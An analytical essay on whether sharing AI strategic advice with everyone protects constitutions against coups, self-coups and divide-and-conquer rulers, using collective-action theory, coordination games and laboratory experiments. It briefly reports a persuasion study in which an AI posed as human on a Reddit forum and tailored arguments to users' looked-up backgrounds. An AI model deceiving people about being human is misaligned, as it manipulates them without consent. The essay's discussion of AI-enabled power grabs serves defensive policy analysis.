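# United Plotters and Divided Defenders: Who Gains When Both Sides Have AI Advice

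## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A small group that wants to take or keep power unlawfully must get past many people who could stop it. Judges can void its orders, legislators can vote against it, soldiers and civil servants can refuse instructions, and journalists, parties and ordinary citizens can make the country hard to run. Political scientists study such attempts as coups, self-coups and democratic backsliding. AI policy researchers took up the subject more recently, because AI systems may soon give expert advice on planning, law, persuasion and negotiation, the skills that a struggle for power requires.

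One proposal for keeping that advice from helping the wrong side is to give it to everyone, but the two sides could not use it in the same way. A group with one leader and one plan can ask an adviser what to do next and then do it. A supreme court, an opposition party, a general staff and a newspaper can each get equally good advice, but each still has to find out what the other three intend. The size of this disadvantage depends on why they fail to act together, and there is more than one reason.

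*Plotters* are a group that tries to take or keep governing power by breaking constitutional limits, from inside or outside the government. *Defenders* are the institutions and people able to stop them, including courts, legislatures, soldiers, officials, the press and civil society, with no one in command of them all.

### Coups, self-coups and the gradual removal of checks

A coup in the ordinary sense is a sudden, illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the elite to unseat a leader. The classic case, according to a primer in Asia Times, is Chile in 1973, when the army under General Augusto Pinochet ousted Salvador Allende's government and imposed military rule.

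In a self-coup, a leader who already lawfully holds office seizes unlawful powers, usually at the expense of the legislature or the courts. South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol tried this in December 2024 and failed.

The gradual removal of checks has no such date. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes one law after another until little constrains the office. In an interview titled *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, gave Venezuela as the best case study. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

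The boundary between the last two kinds is blurry, and writers draw it in different places. Davidson uses "executive coup" for both. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, reserves "self-coup" for rapid and illegal grabs, and verified 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. A broader dataset, in *Incumbent takeovers*, has 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. The narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about resistance, because when soldiers arrive at a parliament, every defender learns of the same alarming event at the same time, whereas the appointment of a fourth loyalist judge looks much like the appointment of the third.

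Plotters who already hold office deserve most of the attention. Davidson told Filan that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but that these democracies look much less robust against executive coups. Asia Times puts the success rate of self-coups at around 80%. That figure needs care because many self-coups take place in autocracies, where few independent defenders remain, and leaders presumably prefer to try when they expect to win. Still, it suggests that a plotter who already has lawful command of part of the state has a large advantage.

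### The proposal to share strategic advice

The proposal to share AI capabilities widely comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. One of their main worries is exclusive access, where a few company executives or officials have far stronger AI than anyone else. They argue that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check".

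They would share some AI skills more widely than others. Military research should stay with a small group overseen by several government bodies, and hacking skills should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Strategic skills, such as forecasting, persuasion and political planning, should go to the public wherever possible. Where public release would do harm, they would still give access to a project's employees and board, to auditors, and to both the executive and the legislature, including people from more than one party. They also point out that a strong strategy adviser could advise on how to prevent a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar recommendation, naming Congress and auditors as recipients when wide release is unsafe.

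This seems right as an answer to exclusive access. But suppose the remedy has worked, and every actor on both sides can consult AI advisers of equal quality. We can call this condition *symmetric access*. It has to cover computing power as well, since, as Davidson and colleagues observe, sharing a model achieves less if only a few people can afford to run it at full strength. Real governments are some way from symmetric access, and their branches take up AI unevenly. From here on, we set aside the case in which only the plotters have the adviser and ask whether equally well-advised defenders would keep the plotters in check.

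A legislature can check a president only if somebody notices the danger, enough members accept the personal consequences of acting and expect support from elsewhere, and the legislature has an effective legal power to use. Good advice clearly helps with noticing the danger, but its effect on the other conditions is much less obvious.

In their Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues write that nearly everyone would abhor a coup by a small group, including people with the political power to prevent one. 80,000 Hours likewise takes prevention to be in almost everyone's interest. Both are probably right about the interest, but it may not lead people to act. Neither source rests its whole case on advice. Davidson and colleagues also call for transparency and for rules that spread decisions over many people, and 80,000 Hours lists AI tools for reasoning and coordination as a measure separate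 from shared access. That separation is sensible because a country could have shared access without those tools.

### What an AI adviser can do

In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that AI was too limited to help much in a coup, but that judgement is now old. As of December 2026, a leading model can complete a software job that would take a skilled person a day or more, with little supervision, and many copies can divide a larger job among themselves. Much of any political campaign, lawful or not, is office work that these models can take on, such as reading statutes, drafting motions and keeping track of who has promised what.

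Evidence about political skill in the narrower sense is thinner. Davidson described to Filan a persuasion experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The system looked up each person's background, tailored its arguments to it, and performed near the top percentile of human commenters. Davidson was speaking from memory, and Filan added that the study would probably never be published because the researchers had broken the forum's rule against passing AI off as human.

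Davidson expected slower progress on strategic planning, for a reason that still holds. A computer can check a program or a proof immediately, so a developer can train a model on millions of graded attempts. Political manoeuvres are harder to grade because they play out over months, other causes affect the outcome, and nobody can rerun them to see whether a different move would have done better.

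Davidson and colleagues also say that the size of AI's advantage in strategy is unclear, partly because adding people to a political campaign seems to bring smaller gains than adding them to a research programme. If that is right, the returns to better advice diminish fairly early. Two sides with good advisers would then differ mainly in their ability to carry out the advice, where the defenders are handicapped.

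### Why a common interest is not enough

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that even if every member of a large group is rational and would gain from achieving a common goal, they will hold back unless somebody compels them or offers each one a separate reward for taking part. This contradicted a common expectation among social scientists of the time, that a group will pursue a common interest much as a single person pursues a personal one.

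The mechanism is *free riding*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as receiving a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. A civil servant who refuses an unlawful order may lose a career and a pension, while the whole country benefits from the constitution that the refusal helped to save. Colleagues who stayed silent benefit too, so each of them does better if somebody else refuses.

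The number of officials affects whether any one of them has a selfish reason to resist. Let *B* be what the constitution's survival is worth to one official, *c* the personal cost of resisting, and *p* the chance that this official's resistance tips the outcome. A purely self-interested official resists only if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. Suppose the constitution's survival is worth ten years' salary to the official and resisting costs one year's salary. Then *p* has to exceed one in ten, which is plausible for a judge on a court of nine but not for one clerk among fifty thousand.

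A better adviser does not change the clerk's payoffs in that calculation. Olson was explicit that the argument holds even when a group agrees unanimously on both the goal and the method, which is about the most that perfect advice could achieve. Better advice might even make things worse, because if the clerk asks what would best serve the clerk's own interests, an accurate adviser may well recommend keeping quiet. Reducing free riding requires changing the payoffs, for instance by giving legal protection to people who refuse or by setting up a fund to pay the salaries of those the plotters dismiss.

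Small groups are a partial exception to the free-rider argument. Olson allowed that they may manage some voluntary action, though usually less than would be best for them, and with the largest member contributing more than its share. In his dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) adds that small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on each member's own contribution. This seems to help plotters, who are few and can promise one another ministries (they have problems of their own, and AI may let them do without some human accomplices). It also applies to some defenders. A dozen party leaders and senior judges are a small group, so the free-rider argument applies much more strongly to citizens and junior officials than to the heads of institutions.

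Olson's theory also assumes self-interest. He had mainly economic organisations in mind and thought the theory was of little use for studying religious or philanthropic ones. Soldiers and judges who take an oath seriously may fall somewhere in between.

### Waiting for each other

People who are willing to do their part can still fail to act. In a *coordination problem*, each party would act only if it expected enough others to act. Suppose each of a hundred commanders will refuse the plotters' orders if he expects at least sixty others to refuse, and will otherwise obey, because a handful of refusers would go to prison. The plot collapses if they all expect the others to refuse, but the same commanders, with the same opinions, will carry it out if they all expect the others to obey.

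This differs from free riding because these commanders join in when they learn that plenty of others are about to resist, whereas a free rider would stay at home.

Davidson explained to Filan how plotters exploit such situations, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. The plotters take the radio station, calmly announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few well-known buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can win this way even though two thirds of it would prefer the old government, because those two thirds don't know they are the majority and can't safely meet to find out.

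The majority lacks *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose an AI adviser privately and correctly tells each of the hundred commanders that ninety of them oppose the coup. Every commander now knows this, but one who is unsure whether the others received or believed the same message still has reason to expect them to obey, and therefore to obey too. Announcing the number to all hundred in one room would remove that doubt, because each commander would see the others hear it.

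Singh describes a common tactic in which plotters gather the top officers, declare that everybody present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Some of the officers never agreed and others gave vague answers, but when nobody objects, each takes the others' silence for consent.

Defenders here need assurance, which is a believable, shared signal of how many will act and when. Information can provide that signal if each defender can see that the others have received it too. AI can therefore help more with this problem than with free riding.

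### Powers that no defender can borrow

The third handicap is *divided authority*, which would remain even if the defenders were brave, public-spirited and certain of one another. Constitutions deliberately split power so that no institution can rule alone, but the split also prevents any institution from mounting a defense alone. A court can declare a decree unlawful but cannot order troops back to barracks, and a general who can order them back has no power to annul the decree.

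The limits also apply in an emergency. Davidson and colleagues say the military would be unlikely to go along if a supreme court baselessly claimed legislative and executive powers. A court that took over the other branches' work to rescue the constitution would therefore probably lose the obedience it was counting on, and it would begin to look like a plotter.

Defenders in this position need a lawful sequence of steps, and each institution has to take its step in time for the next. An AI adviser can help find the sequence, draft the documents, and warn the legislature that the court needs a formal complaint before it can rule, but it cannot give defenders a legal power they lack. When Filan suggested that opponents might use their own AI to stop a president who had automated part of the government, Davidson answered that their AI could analyse and recommend but would have no formal authority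 to act within the political system. If no defender has the legal power the situation requires, only changing the law beforehand would help.

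## Why defenders hold back even when most want to resist

Defenders may have all the legal powers they need and still not use them, because each is waiting to see what the others do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this as a coordination problem among citizens who want to keep a ruler within limits. The ruler corresponds to plotters who already hold office, and the citizens to the defenders.

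### One ruler and two groups

The ruler moves first, either respecting or violating the rights of two groups, A and B. Both groups see what the ruler has done, and each decides whether to challenge the violation or give in without knowing the other's decision. The violation fails only if both groups challenge it, and a group that challenges bears some loss even when the challenge succeeds.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assigned numerical payoffs to the game so that volunteers could play it for money.

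| Outcome | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Violation, both groups give in | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation, only A challenges | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Violation, both groups challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

After a violation, group A gets 2 if it gives in, whatever group B does. If A challenges, it gets 7 if B challenges too and 1 if B does not. If A thinks B will challenge with probability *p*, then challenging is worth 7*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p* to A on average. This exceeds 2 when *p* is greater than 1/6.

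A needs only a one-in-six chance that B will challenge, but *p* is A's estimate of that chance, and B's decision depends in the same way on what it expects A to do. If each expects the other to challenge, both challenge and get 7. If each expects the other to give in, both give in and get 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither group can do better by changing only its own decision. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

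Neither group can free ride in this game. If one stays out while the other challenges, the violation succeeds and the group that stayed out still ends up with 2. Both groups would rather have 7, so they don't disagree about anything, but they can fail just because each doubts that the other will challenge.

The ruler also has a sum to do. Respecting rights brings a safe 6, while a violation brings 12 if it succeeds and 0 if it meets a joint challenge. On these numbers violating pays whenever the chance of a joint challenge is below one half. A ruler who expects resistance therefore holds back, and the groups never have to prove that they would have resisted. (The ruler can also violate the rights of one group and share the proceeds with the other, which makes joint resistance harder still, but the groups may fail even without that.)

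### How many defenders it takes

A self-coup usually has more than two possible opponents. Suppose there are *n* defenders with the same payoffs, who decide independently and succeed only if all of them challenge. If each of the others challenges with probability *r*, a defender who challenges succeeds with probability *r*^(*n* − 1). Challenging is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1/6, so *r* must be greater than (1/6)^(1/(*n* − 1)), which is about 0.64 for five defenders and 0.82 for ten. If ten defenders each think every other defender is 75% likely to challenge, they will all hold back.

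Unanimity is the extreme case, but it occurs in politics. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state legislature to consent to any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for permission to levy a 5% duty on imports, and Rhode Island alone blocked the plan.

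Defending a constitution seldom requires everyone to resist. Plotters may need the army, the courts and the finance ministry all to cooperate, in which case one refusal might be enough to stop them. Suppose that six defenders out of ten are enough, and that those who stay out get a payoff of 2 whatever happens, perhaps because the restored government would punish them. A defender then needs a one-in-six chance that at least five of the nine others will challenge. That requires an *r* of about 0.35, compared with 0.82 if all ten must challenge.

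But a lower threshold can bring free riding back. If everyone benefits when the constitution survives, a defender who stays out of a successful challenge gets 8, one more than those who take part. A self-interested defender then joins only if there is a good chance of being the sixth participant the challenge needs. With these payoffs, that chance is good enough when *r* is between roughly 0.40 and 0.70. Below that range the challenge looks hopeless, and above it the others can probably succeed without another defender.

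All these figures also assume that the defenders decide independently. If all ten act on one public signal, such as a supreme court ruling, they act together or not at all. The chance that the nine others act is then the chance that the signal prompts them to act, and a one-in-six chance is again enough, however many defenders there are.

### What a perfect private adviser would recommend

Under symmetric access, each defender has an AI adviser. Suppose each adviser forecasts better than any human analyst and serves only its client. When group A asks whether to challenge, its adviser has to estimate *p*.

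Suppose both groups have given in to smaller violations before, and each adviser puts the chance of the other group challenging at one in ten. Challenging is then worth 1.6 on average, against 2 for giving in, so each adviser recommends giving in. Both groups do so and get 2 each, when they could have had 7 each by both challenging. Neither adviser made a mistake. Each rightly expected the other group to give in, partly because that group had an equally good adviser.

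Less accurate advisers might have done better here. If both had wrongly estimated *p* at 0.3, both would have recommended a challenge, and it would have succeeded.

Accurate advice does help when the pessimism is mistaken. If B has firmly decided to challenge but A believes that B has lost its nerve, A's adviser can correct A, and A will join in. The soldiers in Singh's account of coups are partly in this position, because they don't know that they are the majority and would learn something from an accurate poll of their comrades' opinions. But many of those comrades will obey as long as they expect the rest to obey, so an accurate forecast of behaviour could predict much less resistance than the poll would suggest.

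Improving each adviser separately therefore doesn't get the groups out of the trap, because A and B have to change what they expect of each other at the same time. An AI system might bring this about if it advised both groups openly and showed each what it had told the other.

### Knowing the ruler's strength and knowing what others will do

The groups in this model know exactly how much resistance it takes to stop the ruler, while real defenders have to guess. This uncertainty changes the problem more than one might expect.

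*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a large population in which each person either attacks a regime or stays out. The regime falls if the share of people who attack reaches θ, which measures the regime's strength. An attacker gains 1 − *c* if the regime falls and loses *c* if it survives, where *c* is a cost between 0 and 1. Staying out has a payoff of zero, so attacking is worthwhile when the chance that the regime falls is at least *c*. Economists use such models for bank runs and currency crises as well as political change. Here the regime is the plotters' new order, and attacking it means resisting.

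Suppose that θ is 0.6 and that this is common knowledge. There are still two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and the regime falls, and one in which nobody attacks and it survives. A complete and public account of the plotters' weaknesses would therefore leave the defenders roughly where groups A and B were, knowing how many people they need without knowing how many will come.

The outcome changes when each person has only a private signal of the regime's strength, with a small error that differs from person to person. Economists call this a global game. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain it with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors. A risky investment pays *v* to each investor if both make it, and *v* − 1 to one who makes it alone, while staying out pays nothing. If both know that *v* is 0.7, they may both invest or both stay out. If they have only slightly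 noisy private signals of *v*, the only strategy left is to invest if the signal is above one half.

An investor whose signal puts *v* above 1 will invest whatever the other investor does. One whose signal is just below 1 knows that the other may well have seen a number above 1, and so invests too. That makes investing attractive at a slightly lower signal, and the same reasoning then applies to still lower signals. A matching argument starts from signals below zero, where nobody invests, and works upwards. The two arguments meet at one half, however small the errors in the signals are.

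An investor at the meeting point thinks the other is equally likely to have a higher or a lower signal, and so equally likely to invest or stay out. With many players, a player at that point thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to act. Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian and point out that players can use it as a shortcut instead of following the whole chain of reasoning.

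With the payoffs in the table, a defender should resist if *p*, the chance that enough others will too, is above 1/6. For two groups, the short cut puts *p* at 1/2, so both should challenge. With five defenders who must all act, *p* is 1/5, which is still enough. With ten it is 1/10, which is too low. If only six of the ten are needed, and those who stay out gain nothing from the victory, the chance that at least five of the other nine act is 1/2, so resistance makes sense again.

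This is a serious argument against the pessimistic conclusion about private advisers. Good advisers would give defenders precise but slightly different private estimates of the plotters' strength, which is the kind of information the theory assumes. But the theory also requires that defenders think the plotters might be weak enough that resisting alone would be worthwhile, and that their private estimates be precise compared with the public information they share. Even then, some plotters would survive. Angeletos and colleagues show that uncertainty about other people's actions limits the size of attacks, so in every equilibrium some regimes survive that a united population could bring down.

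Public information is plentiful in a crisis, and it affects people more than its content alone would justify. Morris and Shin give the example of central bankers, who can move markets by stating the obvious because each trader learns what all the others have heard. For the same reason, an announcement to all hundred commanders in one room achieves more than a hundred private messages. Plotters can also benefit from a false broadcast on a captured radio station, even if every listener's adviser privately corrects it.

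Everyone also learns something from failed resistance. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack a regime repeatedly, and if it survives the first attack, everyone learns that it is not very weak. After that, nobody will attack unless they expect enough others to join, and it is always possible that no further attack takes place. The more aggressive the failed attempt was, the more it discourages the next one. New private information can later make another attack possible, though not certain, especially if people initially believed the regime was strong. AI advisers could presumably supply that information faster.

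### A line that everyone can see

Defenders can avoid much of this guesswork by settling beforehand what will make them act. A written constitution can set a public limit, for instance that the president may not dissolve parliament. If a president violates it, each group challenges the president because it expects the other to do the same, and a president who foresees this respects the limit. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect it because it is in their interest to.

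Cason and Mui describe a repeated version of the argument. Each group challenges every violation as long as the other has always done so, and the ruler respects everyone's rights as long as neither group has ever given in. If either group fails to challenge even once, the ruler violates both groups' rights from then on and both give in. This can keep everyone's rights respected indefinitely if the players care enough about the future, though the arrangement seems fragile because a single lapse ends it permanently.

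Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often come out of crises, with England's Glorious Revolution as a main example. A crisis may help by giving the groups a recent abuse that they can all agree never to tolerate again.

In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast describes the American election of 1800 as a case in which such agreement crossed party lines. Madison and Jefferson feared that the Constitution had failed. But enough supporters of the governing Federalists agreed with Jefferson that their party had used its powers illegitimately, and they switched sides and voted out President John Adams. Voting takes little effort and is fairly safe, so the case is better evidence that people can agree that a government has overstepped its powers than that they will take risks to resist it.

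The same mechanism can support a usurper. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, traces both a ruler's power and the limits on it to focal points, which are outcomes people expect because they stand out from the alternatives. Soldiers obey the person they expect other soldiers to obey. Plotters who announce a new government are trying to get everyone to expect that everyone else will follow it instead of the constitution.

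A line also works only if people agree on whether somebody has crossed it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model this problem with a seller and two buyers. Only a boycott by both buyers can deter the seller from cheating. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so a buyer who feels cheated doesn't know whether the other sees any reason to boycott.

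Hadfield and Weingast argue that the buyers need an institution that publicly classifies conduct as a breach or not, and that it must be common knowledge that both buyers consult it. Its rules have to be clear, and someone, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, must have the authority to settle doubtful cases. The classifications only have to be close enough to each buyer's own views that the buyer prefers enforcing them to having no enforcement at all. For example, an army has little reason to defend a constitution that leaves the army's vital interests unprotected.

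Such a system can tolerate very little ambiguity, because each buyer must be confident about the classification and confident that the others are too. For example, suppose the ten defenders face a decree of doubtful legality, each independently has an 80% chance of judging it unlawful, and success takes all ten. A defender who is certain that the decree is unlawful puts the chance that the other nine agree at 0.8^9, or about 13%. That is less than one in six, so this defender stays out. Others who make the same calculation also stay out, and the decree stands even though about eight of the ten think it is unlawful.

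Plotters can therefore gain by staying close to the line, like the leader who appoints one loyalist judge after another. They gain even more by taking over the court that decides where the line is. A loyal court rules in their favour and leaves the defenders without a signal they all trust.

A private AI lawyer is only a partial remedy. It may correctly tell a general that a decree is void, but the general still needs to know how the finance ministry and the other commanders read it. If a clause is unclear, their advisers may well reach different conclusions.

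### Where the model is too simple

The bad outcome depends on the two groups deciding at the same moment. If A moves first and B can watch, A knows that B will join in, because B then gets 7 by joining and 2 by holding back. So A challenges, and B follows. The same reasoning works for ten defenders acting one after another, if each is sure of what the others want.

Real defenders aren't sure the others will resist, and the risk falls mainly on whoever goes first. Suppose each of ten defenders has a 20% chance of secretly siding with the ruler. The first to move has only a 13% chance that all nine others will follow, and so holds back. A defender who has already watched five others challenge the ruler has a 41% chance that the remaining four will follow. But nobody may ever reach that position, because the earlier defenders hold back.

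The threshold of one in six also comes entirely from the payoffs that Cason and Mui chose. In general, *p* must exceed *L*/(*L* + *G*), where *L* is what a lone challenger loses and *G* is what a successful challenger gains, both compared with giving in. In their version, *L* is 1 and *G* is 5. If a lone challenger goes to prison and *L* is 12, the threshold rises to 12/17, or about 0.71. If the law protects lone challengers so well that *L* is only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.02. Legal protection for people who refuse unlawful orders therefore makes coordination much easier, as well as helping against free riding.

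Treating a court or an army as one player is also a simplification, because the people inside it have their own coordination problem. This may matter less than it seems, since *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rate of resistance when each player was a group.

Finally, the model leaves out police and prosecutors. In a real crisis much of the legal system may still be working, so a prosecutor could charge the plotters and a judge could reinstate the officials they dismissed, which would improve the defenders' payoffs. But a police chief with a warrant for a minister's arrest will want to know whether the army is going to interfere, and so faces the same problem as the other defenders.

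Hadfield and Weingast (2011) built the theory in *What is Law?* for societies in which no state enforces the law. In their later article, they point to ancient Athens, which had a legal order but no specialised enforcement agency, and suggest that the rule of law is unlikely to be feasible where its only enforcer is a state agency with a monopoly of force. This matters most in a self-coup, because the president already commands that agency. Enforcing the constitution then depends on officers and officials who must each decide whether to refuse orders without knowing how many others will.

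## How a single actor keeps defenders apart

To *divide and conquer* is to harm some defenders while rewarding or sparing others, so that they do not resist together. A ruler might threaten the judges, for example, while raising the officers' pay. Threatening the judges, the generals and the newspapers all at once would give them the same reason to fight back. The defenders in the last section all wanted resistance to succeed and only doubted one another, but under divide and conquer, some defenders are better off if it fails.

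### Why the favoured group stands aside

In another version of the same game of one ruler and two groups, the ruler violates only A's rights. A's payoff drops from 8 to 2. Half of the lost 6 is wasted, as confiscated property often is, and the ruler takes the other 3 and gives 1 of them to B.

| Violation of A's rights only | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups give in | 8 | 2 | 9 |
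| Only A challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only B challenges | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both groups challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

B gets 9 by giving in and 7 by joining A in a successful challenge, so B would give in even if it were certain that A was about to challenge. A can work this out, and challenging alone would lower A's payoff from 2 to 1, so A gives in too.

Divide and conquer gives the ruler 8, less than the 12 from successfully robbing both groups. But robbing both is risky, and it is better than a safe 8 only if the chance of a joint challenge is below one third. Divide and conquer leaves the country as a whole poorer, with the three payoffs adding up to 19, compared with 22 when the ruler respects everyone's rights.

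The bribe is not strictly necessary. If the ruler left B alone, B would keep its 8, more than the 7 it would get by helping A. Leaving people alone may therefore be enough when they care only about themselves. The extra payment is useful when B feels some duty towards A.

B's promise to join a challenge doesn't help much when the ruler favours B, because a self-interested B does best by breaking it, and A knows that. The promise is believable when the ruler attacks both groups, because B then does best by keeping it if A acts on it. When the ruler favours B, a successful challenge would still gain A 5 while B loses only 2, so A could compensate B for joining, but the deal would have to bind A to pay.

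### Repetition helps the ruler too

Weingast's answer to divide and conquer relies on the two groups expecting to face the same ruler repeatedly. As in the repeated game of the last section, if a group fails once to challenge the ruler, even over the other group's rights, the ruler robs both groups from then on.

Now the ruler offers B the favoured role. If B refuses and joins A's challenge, it gets 7 in this round and 8 in every later one. If B accepts, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. Let the discount factor δ be the weight B gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Refusing gives B 2 less now but 6 more in each later round. Those later gains are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) now, which exceeds 2 whenever δ is above 1/4, so B needs very little foresight to prefer refusing.

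However, Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also remember what people did. Suppose the ruler robs A and favours B at first. The first time B helps A, the ruler switches to robbing B and favouring A, and stops only if A then helps B in return.

A selfish B will never resist a ruler who acts this way, because giving in brings 9 a round indefinitely and resisting brings at most 8. Only a B that dislikes seeing A robbed has any reason to resist, and it takes a risk by doing so. If A turns out to be selfish, B will permanently be the one robbed, and A will take B's place.

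Sensible players could behave in either of these ways, depending on what B expects after it gives in. B should resist today if it thinks the ruler will soon target everyone, but not if it thinks the favours will last. A ruler who wants to divide people therefore has good reason to look after early collaborators where others can see it.

### Rulers and responders in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested these ideas on students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They ran 42 new sessions with 378 people and compared the results with those of 16 sessions from an earlier study. One person in each group of three played the ruler throughout. The instructions used neutral words, so "Person 1" picked an "earnings square" and Persons 2 and 3 then each chose X or Y. After every round, all three learned what the others had done.

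Some groups stayed together for a single round, some for eight rounds and some for the whole 50-round session. Others continued until an eight-sided die came up 8, which takes eight rounds on average. In about half the sessions, the two responders could also send each other a private message before choosing, saying only whether they intended to challenge. The rulers knew about the messages but couldn't read them.

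Rulers seldom tried to rob both responders at once, and those who did fared badly. Nearly half of these attempts came in the first ten rounds, when the responders jointly resisted 69% of them. At that rate of resistance, a ruler who tries to rob both earns about 3.7 on average, compared with a guaranteed 6 for robbing neither. Rulers learned from this, and after round ten 95.5% of all violations were divide-and-conquer.

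The 69% result is encouraging for the simplest form of the coordination problem. Two people who are both being robbed, and who lose little by trying, usually manage to act together. Acting together was much harder when one of them was getting a share, as the figures for the later rounds show.

| How long a group stayed together | Violations, no messages | Violations, private messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, private messages |
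|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random, eight on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The violation columns show the share of rounds in which the ruler violated somebody's rights, and the resistance columns show the share of divide-and-conquer violations that both responders challenged. Both exclude the first 20 rounds.

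Repeating the game without messages deterred far fewer violations than it could have in theory. In the groups where a die roll decided when the game ended, there was always a seven-in-eight chance of another round, so anyone maximising expected earnings should have had a discount factor of 7/8. That is far above the 1/4 that Weingast's argument requires for players to be able to deter every violation. Rulers in these groups still violated somebody's rights 87.9% of the time, and the difference from the one-round groups was not statistically significant. Only the 50-round groups showed a clear reduction.

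Messages reduced violations in every arrangement, even though they were not binding. One-round groups with messages did about as well as 50-round groups without them.

But results varied widely between sessions. Among the 50-round groups with messages, the violation rate was 10% in one session and 94.4% in another. In some sessions people seem to have settled into resisting, and in others into giving in, as one would expect in a game with several equilibria.

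The payoffs may explain why violations remained so common. Divide and conquer brings the ruler 8 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so in a single round it beats the safe payoff of 6 unless the chance of joint resistance exceeds 25%. Only one of the eight averages in the table, 26.9%, is higher than that, so most rulers who kept dividing their subjects were judging the odds correctly.

### The person who has to be won over

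The favoured responder's message mattered far more than the victim's. Joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced an intention to challenge, but 48% to 70% of the time when both did, depending on how long the groups lasted. This makes sense because everybody already knows the victim is unhappy, whereas a favoured responder who offers to help tells the victim something new.

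Messages also reduced pointless sacrifices, in which only one responder challenged a violation. This happened in 28% to 42% of violations without messages and in 22% to 29% with them.

Across the repeated games, rulers were significantly more likely to stop violating after the favoured responder had resisted, and also more likely to switch victims. Resistance by the victim alone had no detectable effect on either behaviour.

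In Cason and Mui's eight-round games, a favoured responder who resisted divide and conquer could help end the violations but risked becoming the ruler's next target. In some games, the ruler opened with divide and conquer and went on to violate somebody's rights in at least six of the eight rounds. Only the favoured responder resisted the opening move in nine of these games, and the ruler then turned on that person in eight of the nine. Both responders resisted in another 13, and the ruler turned on the favoured one in ten. These counts overstate the danger of resisting because they leave out the games in which resistance worked. In 30 other games, the ruler tried divide and conquer but had given it up by the end, and the favoured responder had resisted in 26 of them.

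In one variation, the experimenters removed much of the risk of resisting by reshuffling the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" every round, so a ruler who met resistance from the favourite couldn't tell in the next round which of the two it had been. Favoured responders then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, almost exactly the 25% at which dividing people stops benefiting the ruler. The responders couldn't exchange messages, so the increase came entirely from hiding who had resisted.

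Secrecy also matters for messages. In an earlier experiment with the one-round game, some rulers could read the responders' messages. Responders who knew this wrote different things, and the rulers used the messages to choose their targets.

The largest effect came from letting people talk freely. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced the single yes-or-no message with open conversation, and joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. With the payoffs above, a ruler who faces a 58% chance of joint resistance earns about 3.4 on average, so divide and conquer no longer pays. Cason and Mui attribute the improvement more to the free wording than to being able to exchange several messages. Victims started talking sooner and more vigorously, while favoured responders more often proposed giving in.

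This is hard to reconcile with the view that non-binding promises are worthless. The likely explanation is that some people are willing to give up a little money to stop a bully, and conversation helps them recognise each other. Conversation may also make people more willing to do so, because a victim who can write whole sentences, rather than only tick a box, can appeal to fairness or warn the favourite about the next round.

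### What student subjects and small stakes can show

In one set of instructions, ten units were worth a dollar, so a favoured responder who joined a successful challenge gave up 20 cents. A colonel who does the same may lose a career or a life. Many people who would give up 20 cents for a principle would not give up that much, so the joint resistance rates probably overstate how often real defenders would resist together.

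The experiments may be too pessimistic in other ways. Their neutral wording left out words such as "constitution" and "oath", which may carry some force. The players were strangers, with no shared profession or history to rely on. They also had dozens of rounds to learn that resistance often fails, whereas most officials face at most one self-coup.

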